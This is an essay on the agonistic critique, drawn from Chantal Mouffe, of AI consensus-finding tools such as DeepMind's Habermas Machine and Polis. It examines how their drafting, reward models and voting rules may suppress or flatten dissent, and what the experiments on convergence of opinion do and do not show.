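# The agonistic critique of AI consensus-finding and deliberation tools

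## What do agonists hold against consensus, and which AI tools are at issue?

Several AI systems now collect people's opinions on a divisive public question and report where those people agree. The best known, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, writes a short statement on behalf of a group that most members should be willing to endorse. Political theorists developed an objection to this kind of agreement decades before the software existed. Agonism is the view that democracy should preserve conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their position. Agonists distrust the search for consensus, whether a committee or a language model conducts it, because they suspect that any consensus leaves somebody out.

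Agonists object to deliberative democracy, especially the version developed by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. To illustrate both the theory and the objection, suppose a city proposes to cap rent increases at 3 percent a year. Most tenants support the cap because they want to stay where they live, and some also think that nobody should lose a home because the neighbourhood has become fashionable. Most landlords oppose it because their repair bills may rise faster than 3 percent, and some also think that owners should be free to decide what they charge.

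### Habermas: legitimacy through reasons

Habermas died on 14 March 2026, according to NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026). His early work introduced the idea of the public sphere, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes as the place outside the state, the economy and the family where private individuals come together to discuss matters of general concern. Such discussion produces what he later called communicative power. A government can use its administrative power to send inspectors and levy fines, but this is legitimate only if citizens have first argued the matter through.

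Deliberative democrats developed this thought against the older and more deflationary aggregative picture, in which democracy is a method for adding up preferences. On that picture, the rent cap passes because the city has more tenants than landlords, and the tenants vote for the cap or for a party that promises it. A deliberative democrat asks what reasons the tenants gave the landlords, and whether they were the kind that a landlord, thinking impartially, could accept. On this view, a law is legitimate when it comes out of public reasoning among free and equal people.

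Habermas's best-known agonist critic, the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, carefully states the theory before she attacks it. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (1999) gives the conditions for a proper deliberation as Seyla Benhabib, a follower of Habermas, formulated them. Everyone has the same chance to speak, to question and to open debate. Everyone may challenge the topic, so a landlord at the hearing can say that the city ought to be discussing why it builds so few homes. Everyone may also challenge the rules of the discussion, so a tenant can object to a hearing at two in the afternoon, when tenants are at work.

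These conditions support a distinction between mere agreement and rational consensus, which is central to much of the later dispute. If the two sides settle on 5 percent because each fears a worse result, they have a mere agreement. They have a rational consensus if they accept the same rule because the arguments for it are sound from everyone's point of view. The more equal, open and free of pressure the discussion, the more likely participants are to arrive at interests they can all share. Habermas called the limiting case the ideal speech situation, in which only the better argument sways anyone. He knew that no actual hearing comes close, and he treated the ideal as a guiding standard. Scholars still dispute whether he meant real debates to aim at agreement at all.

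By the early 1990s, Mouffe notes, Habermas accepted that rational debate cannot settle existential questions about the good life, or some distributive conflicts between interest groups, which only compromise can resolve. If the rent cap were only about how to divide a sum of money between tenants and landlords, Habermas would let them bargain, and he and Mouffe would have little to disagree about. But tenants and landlords rarely argue about the money alone. They also argue about whether a home is a commodity like any other and what owning a building entitles a person to do. Those are questions of justice, which Habermas maintained that reasoning can answer.

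### Mouffe: why there is no consensus without exclusion

Mouffe denies this. Her argument has a definite order, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

Mouffe begins with the claim that some conflicts of value, above all the conflict between liberty and equality, have no rational solution. *The Democratic Paradox* (Mouffe, 2000) traces individual liberty to the liberal tradition, along with the rule of law and human rights, and equality to the democratic tradition, along with rule by the people. The two traditions came together through bitter historical struggles, not out of logical necessity. Each value limits the other, so neither can be perfectly achieved, and people can only negotiate temporary settlements that favour one or the other. A landlord who appeals to the freedom to set a price and a tenant who appeals to equal security each draw on a value their city professes, and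 on Mouffe's account no further principle ranks the two.

*Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2000), a longer version of Mouffe's 1999 article, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain why better discussion could not produce such a consensus. Wittgenstein observed that people can agree in their opinions only if they already agree in a "form of life", a shared way of speaking, acting and judging. Reasons work among people who share a form of life, but beyond it persuasion takes over. Mouffe concludes that no procedure is neutral, because people can follow a procedure only if they already share the practices that give it sense. Habermas regarded the obstacles to ideal discussion as empirical, since people are partial, hurried and unequal but might become less so with effort. Mouffe makes the stronger claim that the obstacles are ontological, because without the particular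 languages, loyalties and habits that make people partial, there would be nobody left to deliberate. She therefore considers the ideal conceptually impossible and thinks it makes no sense to speak of approaching it.

Much depends on the stronger claim, but a reader can accept the first claim without accepting it. Reasoning may fail to settle some disputes and still be able to settle the one over the rent cap.

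Mouffe argues that every consensus excludes someone. Part of this is close to a truism, since ending a discussion means making a decision, and a decision shuts out the alternatives. But she also takes from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist and fierce critic of liberal democracy, the point that a people can govern itself only if it draws a line between those who belong to it and those who do not. She rejects Schmitt's conclusion that liberal democracy must therefore destroy itself. In the 1980s, she and Ernesto Laclau had argued that power forms groups as well as acting on existing ones, and that a social order that looks natural is the result of someone's earlier victory. They called this hegemony. Mouffe describes every consensus as the "temporary result of a provisional hegemony".

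Suppose the hearing on the rent cap ends with a statement that everyone in the room accepts: responsible tenants deserve security, and landlords deserve a fair return. Somebody will still have to decide which tenants are responsible, and a family in arrears may find that it is not covered. The statement leaves out the newcomer who has no lease and was not in the room. It also excludes the view of the tenant who came to say that nobody should profit from housing, because it assumes that landlords should earn a return. In the 1999 article, Mouffe borrows a similar case from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, cannot show that anyone has broken a rule against her. Her complaint is that she never had a voice in the conversation that made the rules, because the moral consensus around her denied her one.

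Mouffe objects to disguised exclusion, not to exclusion itself. Her clearest illustration concerns John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, who wanted principles that all "reasonable" citizens could accept. Mouffe points out that his reasonable citizens are the ones who already accept the basics of liberalism, so their consensus on liberal principles is unsurprising. She agrees with Rawls that a liberal democracy must exclude doctrines that would overthrow it, but she objects that he presents this as a moral requirement when it is a political decision that somebody should answer for. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale at the city hearing. If the participants describe their sentence as a truce, the tenant who rejects it is an opponent who lost this round, but if they describe it as what reasonable people think, she is unreasonable and nobody has to keep arguing with her.

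Mouffe also predicts that where parties crowd into the centre and offer voters no real alternatives, people will still want something to fight for and will find it in religious, national or ethnic identities, or in non-negotiable moral demands. Right-wing populists will then gain because they are the only visible opposition. She had in mind Tony Blair's Britain and Bill Clinton's United States. She supports this causal claim with examples from the politics of the day but no systematic comparison.

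### Enemies, adversaries and a consensus that stays in dispute

Mouffe wants a particular kind of conflict, which she calls agonism. It takes place between adversaries, whom she defines as people whose ideas we combat but whose right to defend them we do not question. Antagonism is conflict between enemies, who deny each other's legitimacy. For Mouffe, the task of democratic politics is to turn antagonism into agonism. This task never ends, because the potential for hostility, which she calls "the political", is inherent in human relations. She uses "politics" to mean the practices and institutions that contain it.

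An adversary is also more than a competitor. Two firms bidding for a contract want the same thing and accept the terms of the contest, whereas tenants and landlords may disagree about how a city should be organized. For Mouffe, changing sides is therefore more like a conversion than like losing an argument. She regards compromises as an ordinary part of politics, but only as pauses in a continuing struggle. She could accept a 5 percent rent cap that both sides plan to reopen after the next election.

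A shared commitment to liberty, equality and the institutions of democracy keeps adversaries from becoming enemies, even though they disagree about what liberty and equality mean and how to apply them. Mouffe calls this a "conflictual consensus". The landlords' association and the tenants' union both sincerely say that they stand for freedom and fairness, but they disagree about whose freedom, and fairness in what. So Mouffe does ask for some consensus and set limits to pluralism, but she wants people to recognize that both the consensus and the limits are political. She also wants passions to have an outlet in the contest between clear alternatives, whereas deliberative democrats, as she reads them, would rather keep passions out of public life for the sake of agreement.

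Other theorists share Mouffe's suspicion of consensus but disagree with her about the purpose of conflict. Demirci (2026), in *Consensus and Agonism in Democratic Theory*, groups William Connolly, Bonnie Honig and Jacques Rancière as thinkers who want politics to make marginalized differences visible. Connolly relies less on opposed camps than on an ethos in which people treat their own deepest convictions as open to contest, and he hopes this can lead opponents to respect each other. Honig focuses on the people and claims that even a good rule leaves out, and wants politics to keep reopening the rule on their account. For Rancière, politics comes before any contest between recognized adversaries. It happens when people whom the existing order does not count as speakers act as equals anyway, as subtenants without a lease would if they walked into a hearing and took the microphone. Mouffe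 remarks that Connolly's and Honig's agonism leaves open the possibility that politics and ethics might one day coincide, an optimism she does not share.

### Tools that write a statement and tools that draw a map

The Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers published in *Science* in 2024, belongs to a class of tools that produce one text for a group. Each participant privately writes an opinion. Language models then draft candidate statements and predict how each participant would rate them, and the winning draft goes back to the group for criticism and revision. The result is a short group statement that the AI mediator writes on behalf of everyone. For the rent cap, it might favour a moderate limit with an allowance for repairs. Participants may reject the statement, but they respond to a single proposal in which the software has worded their shared position.

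Other tools map clusters of opinion. The standard example is Polis, an open-source platform that organizers in Taiwan used in 2015 to consult the public on regulating Uber. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but cannot reply to one another. The software then groups people who voted alike, plots the groups on a chart, and lists both the statements that divide them and those that draw support across groups. A map of the rent cap dispute might show tenants and small landlords close together on repairs and far apart on price. It might also reveal a cluster that neither side had thought of, such as people who own one flat and rent another.

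Habermas had no part in the machine named after him. A 2025 blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"*, summarizes a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* article of 16 April 2025 in which he complained that the name apparently served promotional purposes and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any project or service in future. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) relays the same article and adds that nobody had asked for his approval. The philosopher Bernard Reber agrees with Habermas. In *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, he calls the machine misnamed and thinks that recent inventions in AI and democracy resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation.

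The agonists aimed their objection at Habermas, but it still applies if Reber is right that the machine is not Habermasian. Mouffe rejects the aggregative model as well as the deliberative one because both leave out passions and collective identities, and a survey that adds up private opinions is aggregative. Her objections to both models could apply to a tool that gathers opinions one by one and then presents the result as common reasoning.

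### Three charges

Mouffe wrote about parties and philosophers, so her argument does not apply to software without some translation. Three charges come out of it.

One charge is that the tools suppress legitimate dissent. An opponent of a rent cap may read a statement presented as the whole group's view and give up an objection that nobody has answered. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so a shift toward agreement does not prove suppression. Supporting the charge requires evidence of why people changed their minds and whether those who still disagreed had a way to say so.

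Another objection is that the tools flatten minority positions. The minority here means the participants who hold the less common opinion on the question, whatever their demographic group, such as landlords in a room of tenants. Flattening can happen even if no participant changes their mind, because it occurs in the wording of the statement. For example, "Nobody should profit from housing" may become "some participants raised concerns about affordability", which is no longer the same demand. Researchers can check for this by comparing what people wrote with the statement.

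The broadest charge is depoliticization, which means treating a question that involves a choice between conflicting interests or values as if it had a technical or neutral answer. Evidence can address the technical question of whether the rent cap slows the building of new flats, but it can't settle how many unbuilt flats are acceptable in exchange for letting sitting tenants stay. An economist who claims to have calculated that number has made a political choice without admitting it. Mouffe brought this charge against the "third way" politicians of the 1990s, who spoke as if politics took place on neutral terrain and some solution could satisfy everybody. They treated globalization as a fate imposed by technology, while she saw it as a move in a struggle over power and thought other policies could resist it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas raised a version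 of the same worry in his essays of the 1960s, warning that small groups of experts were turning politics into administration and depoliticizing ordinary citizens. The agonists share this fear with Habermas but disagree with him about whether more deliberation is the cure.

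## How does the Habermas Machine turn separate opinions into one statement?

A group statement can lose dissent when a language model drafts it, when a second model predicts which drafts each person will like, and when a voting rule picks the winner. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine in enough detail to examine each step.

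### From private opinions to a second vote

Most groups had five members, all adults living in the UK, and worked through three questions in about an hour. For each question, participants had five minutes to write their opinion in 10 to 200 words, and they wrote 65 on average. They never saw one another's texts. This is caucus mediation, in which each participant deals only with the mediator. If a hearing on the rent cap were run this way, a landlord could say something unpopular without anyone shouting him down. But he could not question a tenant, and the tenants would learn of his objection only if it appeared in a statement.

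The Habermas Machine gives all the opinions to a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task, in this case group statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. The model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.

A second, much smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters then predicts how each participant would receive each candidate. This is the personalized reward model. It takes in the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and gives the candidate a score. To train it, the researchers took rankings that real participants had made, broke them into pairs, and adjusted the model so that the statement a person preferred tended to score higher. They used a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the gap between two scores matters. If statements s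 and t have scores r(s) and r(t), the predicted probability that this person prefers s is

1 / (1 + e^(r(t) − r(s)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a probability of about 73 percent.

The software uses the scores to predict how each participant would rank the 16 candidate statements. It treats these rankings as ballots in a simulated election and outputs the winner. At this stage, no participant has read any of the candidates. According to an explainer titled *Habermas Machine*, the software went through this cycle four times, so participants received four winning statements.

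The participants then rate and rank the four statements, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings. Each person writes a private critique of that winner. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and puts them through simulated elections as before. The participants rank the revised statements too, then choose between the first winner and the winning revision.

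The critique is a dissenter's best chance to change the statement. The tenant who thinks that nobody should profit from housing can write that the statement has dropped her view, and the next drafts may restore it. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have favoured a text because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements that drew on those critiques against statements that did not. The groups ranked the first kind higher. This shows that critiques make a statement more popular with the group, but not that the revision satisfies the person who wrote the critique.

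Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators, who were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus for each winning statement. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, in a version of the task where nobody wrote critiques of the human mediator's text. The researchers then tested versions of the machine with parts removed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay on the machine, reports that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. Because that election chooses among the drafts, the choice deserves at least as much scrutiny as the drafting.

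### How the machine counts votes

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time, as *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines it. For each pair of statements, the method counts how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats every other statement in these comparisons wins.

Sometimes no statement beats every other one head to head, because the majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank statements X, Y and Z. X beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. The Schulze method looks for chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest margin. The chain from X to Z through Y has margins of 5 and 3, so its strength is 3. Z beats X directly, but only by 1. X also has the stronger chain against Y (5 against 1), so X wins.

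Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that satisfies independence of clones. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under a rule with this property, adding or removing a clone cannot change which side wins. This matters more here than in a town election, because a model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions is likely to produce some near-duplicates.

Other voting rules can go badly wrong when the model produces near-copies of a statement. If each person votes only for a favourite, three tenants might split their votes among three wordings of their statement and lose to two landlords who vote for the same one. Under a Borda count, which gives a statement one point for every rival ranked below it, copies can instead help a statement win. Suppose three tenants rank their statement T above the landlords' statement L, and two landlords rank L above T.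 T wins by 3 points to 2. If the model adds a slightly clumsier copy of L, which everybody ranks just below L, then L wins by 7 points to 6. Under the Schulze method, T wins with or without the copy, because three of the five people prefer it to either version of L.

Duplicates are common in practice. Delemazure examined 2,581 elections from DeepMind's data, in each of which five people ranked four statements, and found perfect clones in 36.5 percent of them, compared with about 17.3 percent expected from random rankings. But the guarantee covers only perfect clones. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, the Schulze method can fail even if only a tiny share of voters rank the two near-copies apart. Delemazure also tested pairs of statements that exactly one of the five participants had separated, using Ranked Pairs, a similar rule, in place of Schulze. Removing either statement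 left the outcome intact for 83 percent of these pairs, compared with 71 percent under a Borda count.

### The predecessor that averaged ratings

An earlier DeepMind system counted differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a fine-tuned Chinchilla write 16 candidates, and also trained a reward model to predict how far each participant would agree. But they combined the predicted scores directly, using a social welfare function, which is a formula from economics that turns individual levels of well-being into one figure for the group:

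W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the participants' predicted levels of agreement, and α sets how heavily inequality between them counts. When α is 0, W is the ordinary mean, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. When α is 1, W is defined separately as the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score. They call this extreme Rawlsian, because Rawls argued for the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off, which here means the participant predicted to agree least with the statement.

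In 40.8 percent of cases where a question had divided a group, the system that chose by the mean produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also depended on what individual participants had written. When Bakker and colleagues silently withheld some opinions from the model, the participants who had written them agreed less with the result, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated the writing about as highly as the others did.

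In this earlier system, fine-tuning raised agreement more than selection did, at least on topics similar to those in the training data. So the simulated election's dominant role in the later machine may not extend to every tool of this kind.

DeepMind's researchers gave up averaging scores because it assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and rewards people who exaggerate, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains. Rankings avoid that assumption and leave less room for exaggeration, but they discard any information about how strongly the losers object.

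### One set of ratings, three winners

In an invented example, three tenants and two landlords rate three statements about a rent cap from 1 to 7. Statement A gives the majority's view that the city should cap increases at 3 percent. Statement B is a soft compromise, saying that tenants deserve protection from steep increases and landlords deserve a fair return. Statement C says that the group disagrees about whether an owner should be free to set the rent, and that more data on repair costs would not settle the disagreement.

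| Statement | Each of 3 tenants | Each of 2 landlords | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: majority view | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B: soft compromise | 6 | 4 | **5.2** | 4 |
| C: what divides the group | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | **5** |

The Schulze method picks A, which beats each rival by 3 to 2. The landlords could hardly dislike A more, but their ballots show only that they ranked it last, and would have been the same if they had found it tolerable. Choosing the statement with the highest mean rating gives B. Choosing the one with the highest minimum rating gives C, the only statement that nobody rates below 5.

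Raising the parameter α changes the winner from B to C. Multiplying the scores still favours B, by about 5.1 to 5.0. At an α of exactly 2, B's score falls to 5.0 and the two statements tie, and at any higher value C wins. A setting that no member of the group chose can therefore determine whether the group publishes a compromise or an account of its disagreement.

An agonist has reason to object to two of these outcomes. If the software publishes A as the whole group's statement, it attributes to the landlords a view they reject. B is the sort of agreement Mouffe warns about, since each side can endorse it while meaning something different by "fair". C comes closest to what she wants because it still shows the two sides as opponents. But the minimum rule, which selects C, is easy to abuse. A single tenant could defeat C by rating it at 1, and anyone could block every statement except a favourite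 by rating all the others at 1. The mean can be manipulated too. If one landlord lowered B from 4 to 1 and raised C from 5 to 7, the mean would fall to 4.6 for B and rise to 5.4 for C.

These ratings are invented, and Bakker and colleagues did not find such differences among real participants. They had the system choose statements by the mean, the product and the minimum rating, and asked people to rate the results. No rule's statements did reliably better by that rule's own standard. In the only statistically significant comparison, the strongest dissenter rated statements chosen by the mean higher than those chosen by the minimum, the rule meant to please that dissenter. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already raises the lowest rating, so the rules favour similar statements.

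That is plausible, but the drafts may not have differed enough for the rules to pick different ones. If all 16 candidates resemble B, every rule will pick something like B. Noise in the predicted scores would also make differences between the rules harder to detect. And all three rules take account of how much people agree. The experiment did not include a majority rule, so it cannot show that the later move to the Schulze method was harmless to dissenters.

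In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call the Schulze method inherently majoritarian because even a slight majority can override everyone else. They acknowledge DeepMind's evidence that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but point out that this holds on average across many groups and does not guarantee such influence in any particular group.

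Chooi and colleagues also criticize the machine for independence of clones, the property that adding copies of an option doesn't change which option wins. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and everyone regards the neutral ones as interchangeable. A rule that ignores copies treats this as a contest between two options, so the insult wins if a bare majority prefers it. Chooi and colleagues argue that the insult's rarity in the model's output is itself a reason to let a small group block it.

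They propose a guarantee called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in the early 1980s. It gives every coalition blocking power in proportion to its size. A coalition with 40 percent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 60 percent of the available statements to it. In the rent example, the two landlords are 40 percent of the group. They can block A because they prefer both B and C to it, which is about 67 percent of the statements. The three tenants are 60 percent of the group, so their threshold is 40 percent, and they can block C because they prefer both A and B to it. Nobody can block B, because the tenants prefer only A to it and the landlords prefer only C, and one statement in three is below both thresholds.

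Under the veto core, the landlords can block the majority's statement, and the group gets the soft compromise. This answers the complaint that a majority can speak for people who reject its view, but not the complaint that agreement hides conflict, because the majority also has a veto and this rules out the statement describing the conflict.

Chooi and colleagues tested how far the Schulze method departs from this standard by having a language model simulate 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each and rank all 100 statements. They then measured, roughly, what share of voters one would have to disregard in each coalition so that none could block the winner. On abortion, the topic where the Schulze method did worst, the average was 0.0108, or about 1 percent, compared with 0.0008 for a method built around vetoes. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes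 did far worse, at 0.0865, and on that topic was worse than choosing at random. If simulated voters are any guide, the Schulze method usually comes close to respecting every coalition but can fail to do so in exceptional cases. In a group of five, three people who agree with one another are enough to produce such a case.

### Dissent that never reaches the ballot

A voting rule can only choose among statements that have been written. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that the machine has no special mechanism for producing varied candidates, beyond a check that it does not propose the same one twice. If every draft takes a middle position, C will not be among them.

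The simulated elections narrow the choice further, from 64 candidates (four cycles of 16 drafts) to the four that participants see. All four won under the same rule, applied to the same predicted preferences. In the rent example, if every batch contained a version of A, all four finalists would be versions of A, and the landlords' vote would decide only the wording. The many clones that Delemazure found are consistent with this narrowing, but they would also appear if group members really agreed about which statements are best.

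Generating more candidate statements does not necessarily help. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports tests of a rebuilt Habermas Machine that used a smaller model, Gemma 2, and between 1 and 50 candidates. Statements received an egalitarian score based on how improbable they were from the participants' points of view, with lower scores being better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate, 15.55 with fifty, and higher at every size tested in between. The tests used model scores and no human judges, but they do not support the idea that more candidates alone will produce a better statement for the person it serves worst.

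One remedy is to let others write candidate statements. In *Habermolt* (2026), an AI agent represents each participant and can add its own statement if it finds an important position missing. That would put C on the ballot, but *Habermolt* also counts votes by the Schulze method, so with these ratings C would still lose to A by 3 to 2.

The reward model can also mispredict what a person wants, because its only evidence about each participant is a short text. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that it may do worse for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. Suppose one landlord writes, "By all means cap the rents, and I'll cap the repairs," and the reward model treats the sarcasm as support and predicts the ratings a tenant would give. The mean for A rises from 4.6 to 5.8 and the mean for B only from 5.2 to 5.6, so choosing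 the highest mean now selects A, the majority's view, instead of B, the compromise. The result under the Schulze method doesn't change, because A was already winning. But in a group of three landlords and two tenants, C would win by 3 to 2, and the same mistake would make A win instead.

The explainer *Habermas Machine* describes a test in the paper's supplementary materials in which the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much bigger and newer model than the reward model, to predict people's rankings without any special training. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. Training on real preferences evidently matters a great deal, so it is important whose preferences the training data contain. When Bakker and colleagues trained the earlier reward model, they discarded the ratings of anyone whose first and second ratings of the same statements differed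 too much, and kept 67 percent of their participants. They sensibly wanted to exclude people who were clicking at random. But the filter would also remove someone who was genuinely torn, so the model may have had little chance to learn how such people respond.

Participants can correct some of these errors when they vote. A landlord whose preferences the reward model predicted wrongly can still rank the four finalists herself, but she cannot bring back a draft that lost in the simulation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests showing participants the predictions about them and letting them make corrections during the deliberation, or asking them for clarification when a prediction is uncertain. If the landlord could see that the software had recorded her as a supporter of the rent cap, she could object before it counted her predicted vote.

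## Did participants' views converge, and what would that show?

A participant can vote for a group statement without changing sides. A landlord might rank one draft first because it mentions repair bills, and still oppose the rent cap as firmly as before. He and the tenants then have some common ground, meaning propositions that a group accepts for the purposes of discussion, even if some members don't believe them. The charge that AI mediators suppress dissent is about whether people give up their positions, and why. In experiments on the Habermas Machine involving 5,734 people in the UK, Tessler and colleagues measured both how people responded to the statements and where they stood on the questions.

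### Preferred statements and changed positions

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56 percent to 44. The researchers had recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate, so the mediators were not professionals. In each round, the other members read one statement by the machine and one by the mediator. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words to the mediators' 105), and length affected the ratings, but participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. A panel of 155 outsiders also found them clearer and more informative.

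This is a modest lead over amateurs in writing statements. Every participant could have preferred the machine's wording without changing their opinion.

The researchers asked participants before and after each session how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". They then calculated a group agreement score, the difference between the percentages of members on the two sides. If three tenants support the rent cap and two landlords oppose it, the score is 60 minus 40, or 20 points. It rises to 60 if one landlord switches sides and to 100 if both do.

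In the three main sets of groups, which had 1,692 members in all, the score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. The share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in the first set and by similar amounts in the other two.

One person changing sides can move a group of five by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one person joining the larger side in every five discussions. This rise is consistent with the larger-sounding jump in unanimity if many of the people who moved were the last holdouts in their groups. If a single opponent came over in each newly unanimous group, those conversions alone would account for about 6 of the 8.6 points in the first set. The true figure may be lower, since some of these people may have started out neutral. Agonists worry about exactly these lone dissenters, and we can't tell from an average what changed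 their minds.

Participants' own accounts are more mixed. They reported no change of view after 60.3 percent of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group after 30.1 percent. Yet when asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion 66.6 percent of the time. Even if everyone who reported a change chose the group statement, in at least 26.9 percent of rounds a participant reported no change and still preferred it. The machine may have written better than they did, or their views may have shifted without their noticing. An unnoticed shift would trouble an agonist more than an open change of mind, because participants cannot contest a concession they are unaware of making.

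The agreement score also doesn't show whether a dissenter has stopped participating. The explainer *Habermas Machine* reproduces a session on compulsory voting in which four of the five participants came to think that the government should not fine people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed at the end, but had stopped taking part by the time the group wrote its critiques. The explainer gives no reason. One case proves little, but a group can get the same score whether its dissenter argued to the end or gave up.

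All these measurements come from the session. The article reports no follow-up, so it doesn't show whether a landlord who came to support the rent cap still did a week later.

### Reasons, majorities or mediation

Tessler and colleagues checked whether people changed their views merely because they learned what others thought. They recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change.

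The article's summary describes this as people directly exchanging views, but participants rated written opinions and held no discussion. When people do talk, their views can converge without a machine-written statement. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank during discussion by 0.37 points in the control condition and by 0.56 points among people who had prepared with an AI that guided their reflection. Over the whole experiment, however, individuals in the different conditions changed their opinions by about the same amount. According to the paper, opinion shifts after such preparation could come from good reflection or from unwanted steering by the AI.

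The comparison groups also differed from the main groups in more than one way, since they wrote no critiques and so had less opportunity to rethink their opinions. The experiment shows that reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce convergence, but there are still several possible explanations for why the main groups converged.

The designers favour persuasion as the explanation. They report that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more that participant's later position reflected where the other members had started. They take this to mean that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. The influence could also run the other way, because someone who is already moving towards the others' view will naturally endorse a statement that sums it up.

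Another explanation is that people drifted toward the majority. About 77 percent of rounds began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent, depending on the set of groups. If people changed sides at random, minorities would grow more often than majorities, because in a group split three to two, three people can leave the majority and only two can join it. Something other than chance was therefore moving people toward the larger side.

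The researchers tested whether people had moved toward the majority simply because they had seen more statements leaning its way. They found no relation between the share of such statements and the movement, and concluded that the content of the statements must have produced the shift. That conclusion goes too far, because a participant may need only one statement to work out which side is larger, in which case seeing more would make no difference.

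But a shift toward the majority need not come from social pressure. In a group split four to one, the dissenter encounters four people's opposing arguments, while each of the others encounters only one person's. Even if everybody responded to reasons alone, the majority view would tend to gain support. Some of the evidence also counts against social pressure. Participants gave their ratings privately, so they had nobody to please. The 372 people who read one another's opinions could also see which view most of their group held, and their views did not shift. However, they did not see a text presented as the view of the group, and such a text may carry an authority that four separate opinions do not.

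A third possibility is that caucus mediation produces convergence whether the mediator is a human or a machine. In an exploratory analysis of the contest with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds that the human's statement won. If that is right, the agonist's complaint applies to a practice much older than language models, and AI adds speed and scale to it. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needed several minutes.

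The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In all those rounds, participants had also read the machine's statement, so either text could have moved them. The analysis is also limited to rounds in which the human mediator did unusually well. A cleaner test would assign some groups to a human mediator alone and others to the machine alone.

More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because different changes of mind can produce the same totals. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) makes this point about research on deliberation in general, which usually tracks the average opinion or the spread of opinions. Suppose the group's vote on the rent cap goes from 3–2 to 4–1 in favor. One landlord may have joined the tenants, or both landlords may have come to support the cap while one tenant, worried about repairs, turned against it. The second group has rethought the question much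 more thoroughly, but both have an agreement score of 60.

### The virtual assembly

In their last experiment, the designers looked for shifts in opinion across groups as well as within them. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Participants did not hear from experts or gather facts, as they normally would in a citizens' assembly.

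Opinion moved most clearly on prisons and asylum. Support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the number of people in prison, and from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. There was weaker evidence of rising support for encouraging national pride (42 to 57 percent), a higher minimum wage (77 to 85 percent) and reaching net zero emissions (75 to 80 percent). Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the change in ratings was too small to distinguish from chance.

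The result on prisons is consistent with both persuasion and a pull toward the majority, since most participants supported the winning side from the start. On asylum, only 39 percent began in favour, so supporters were the smaller side unless more than a fifth of participants were neutral. A pull toward the majority should have reduced their numbers, but support grew. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the process merely wears down whoever is outnumbered.

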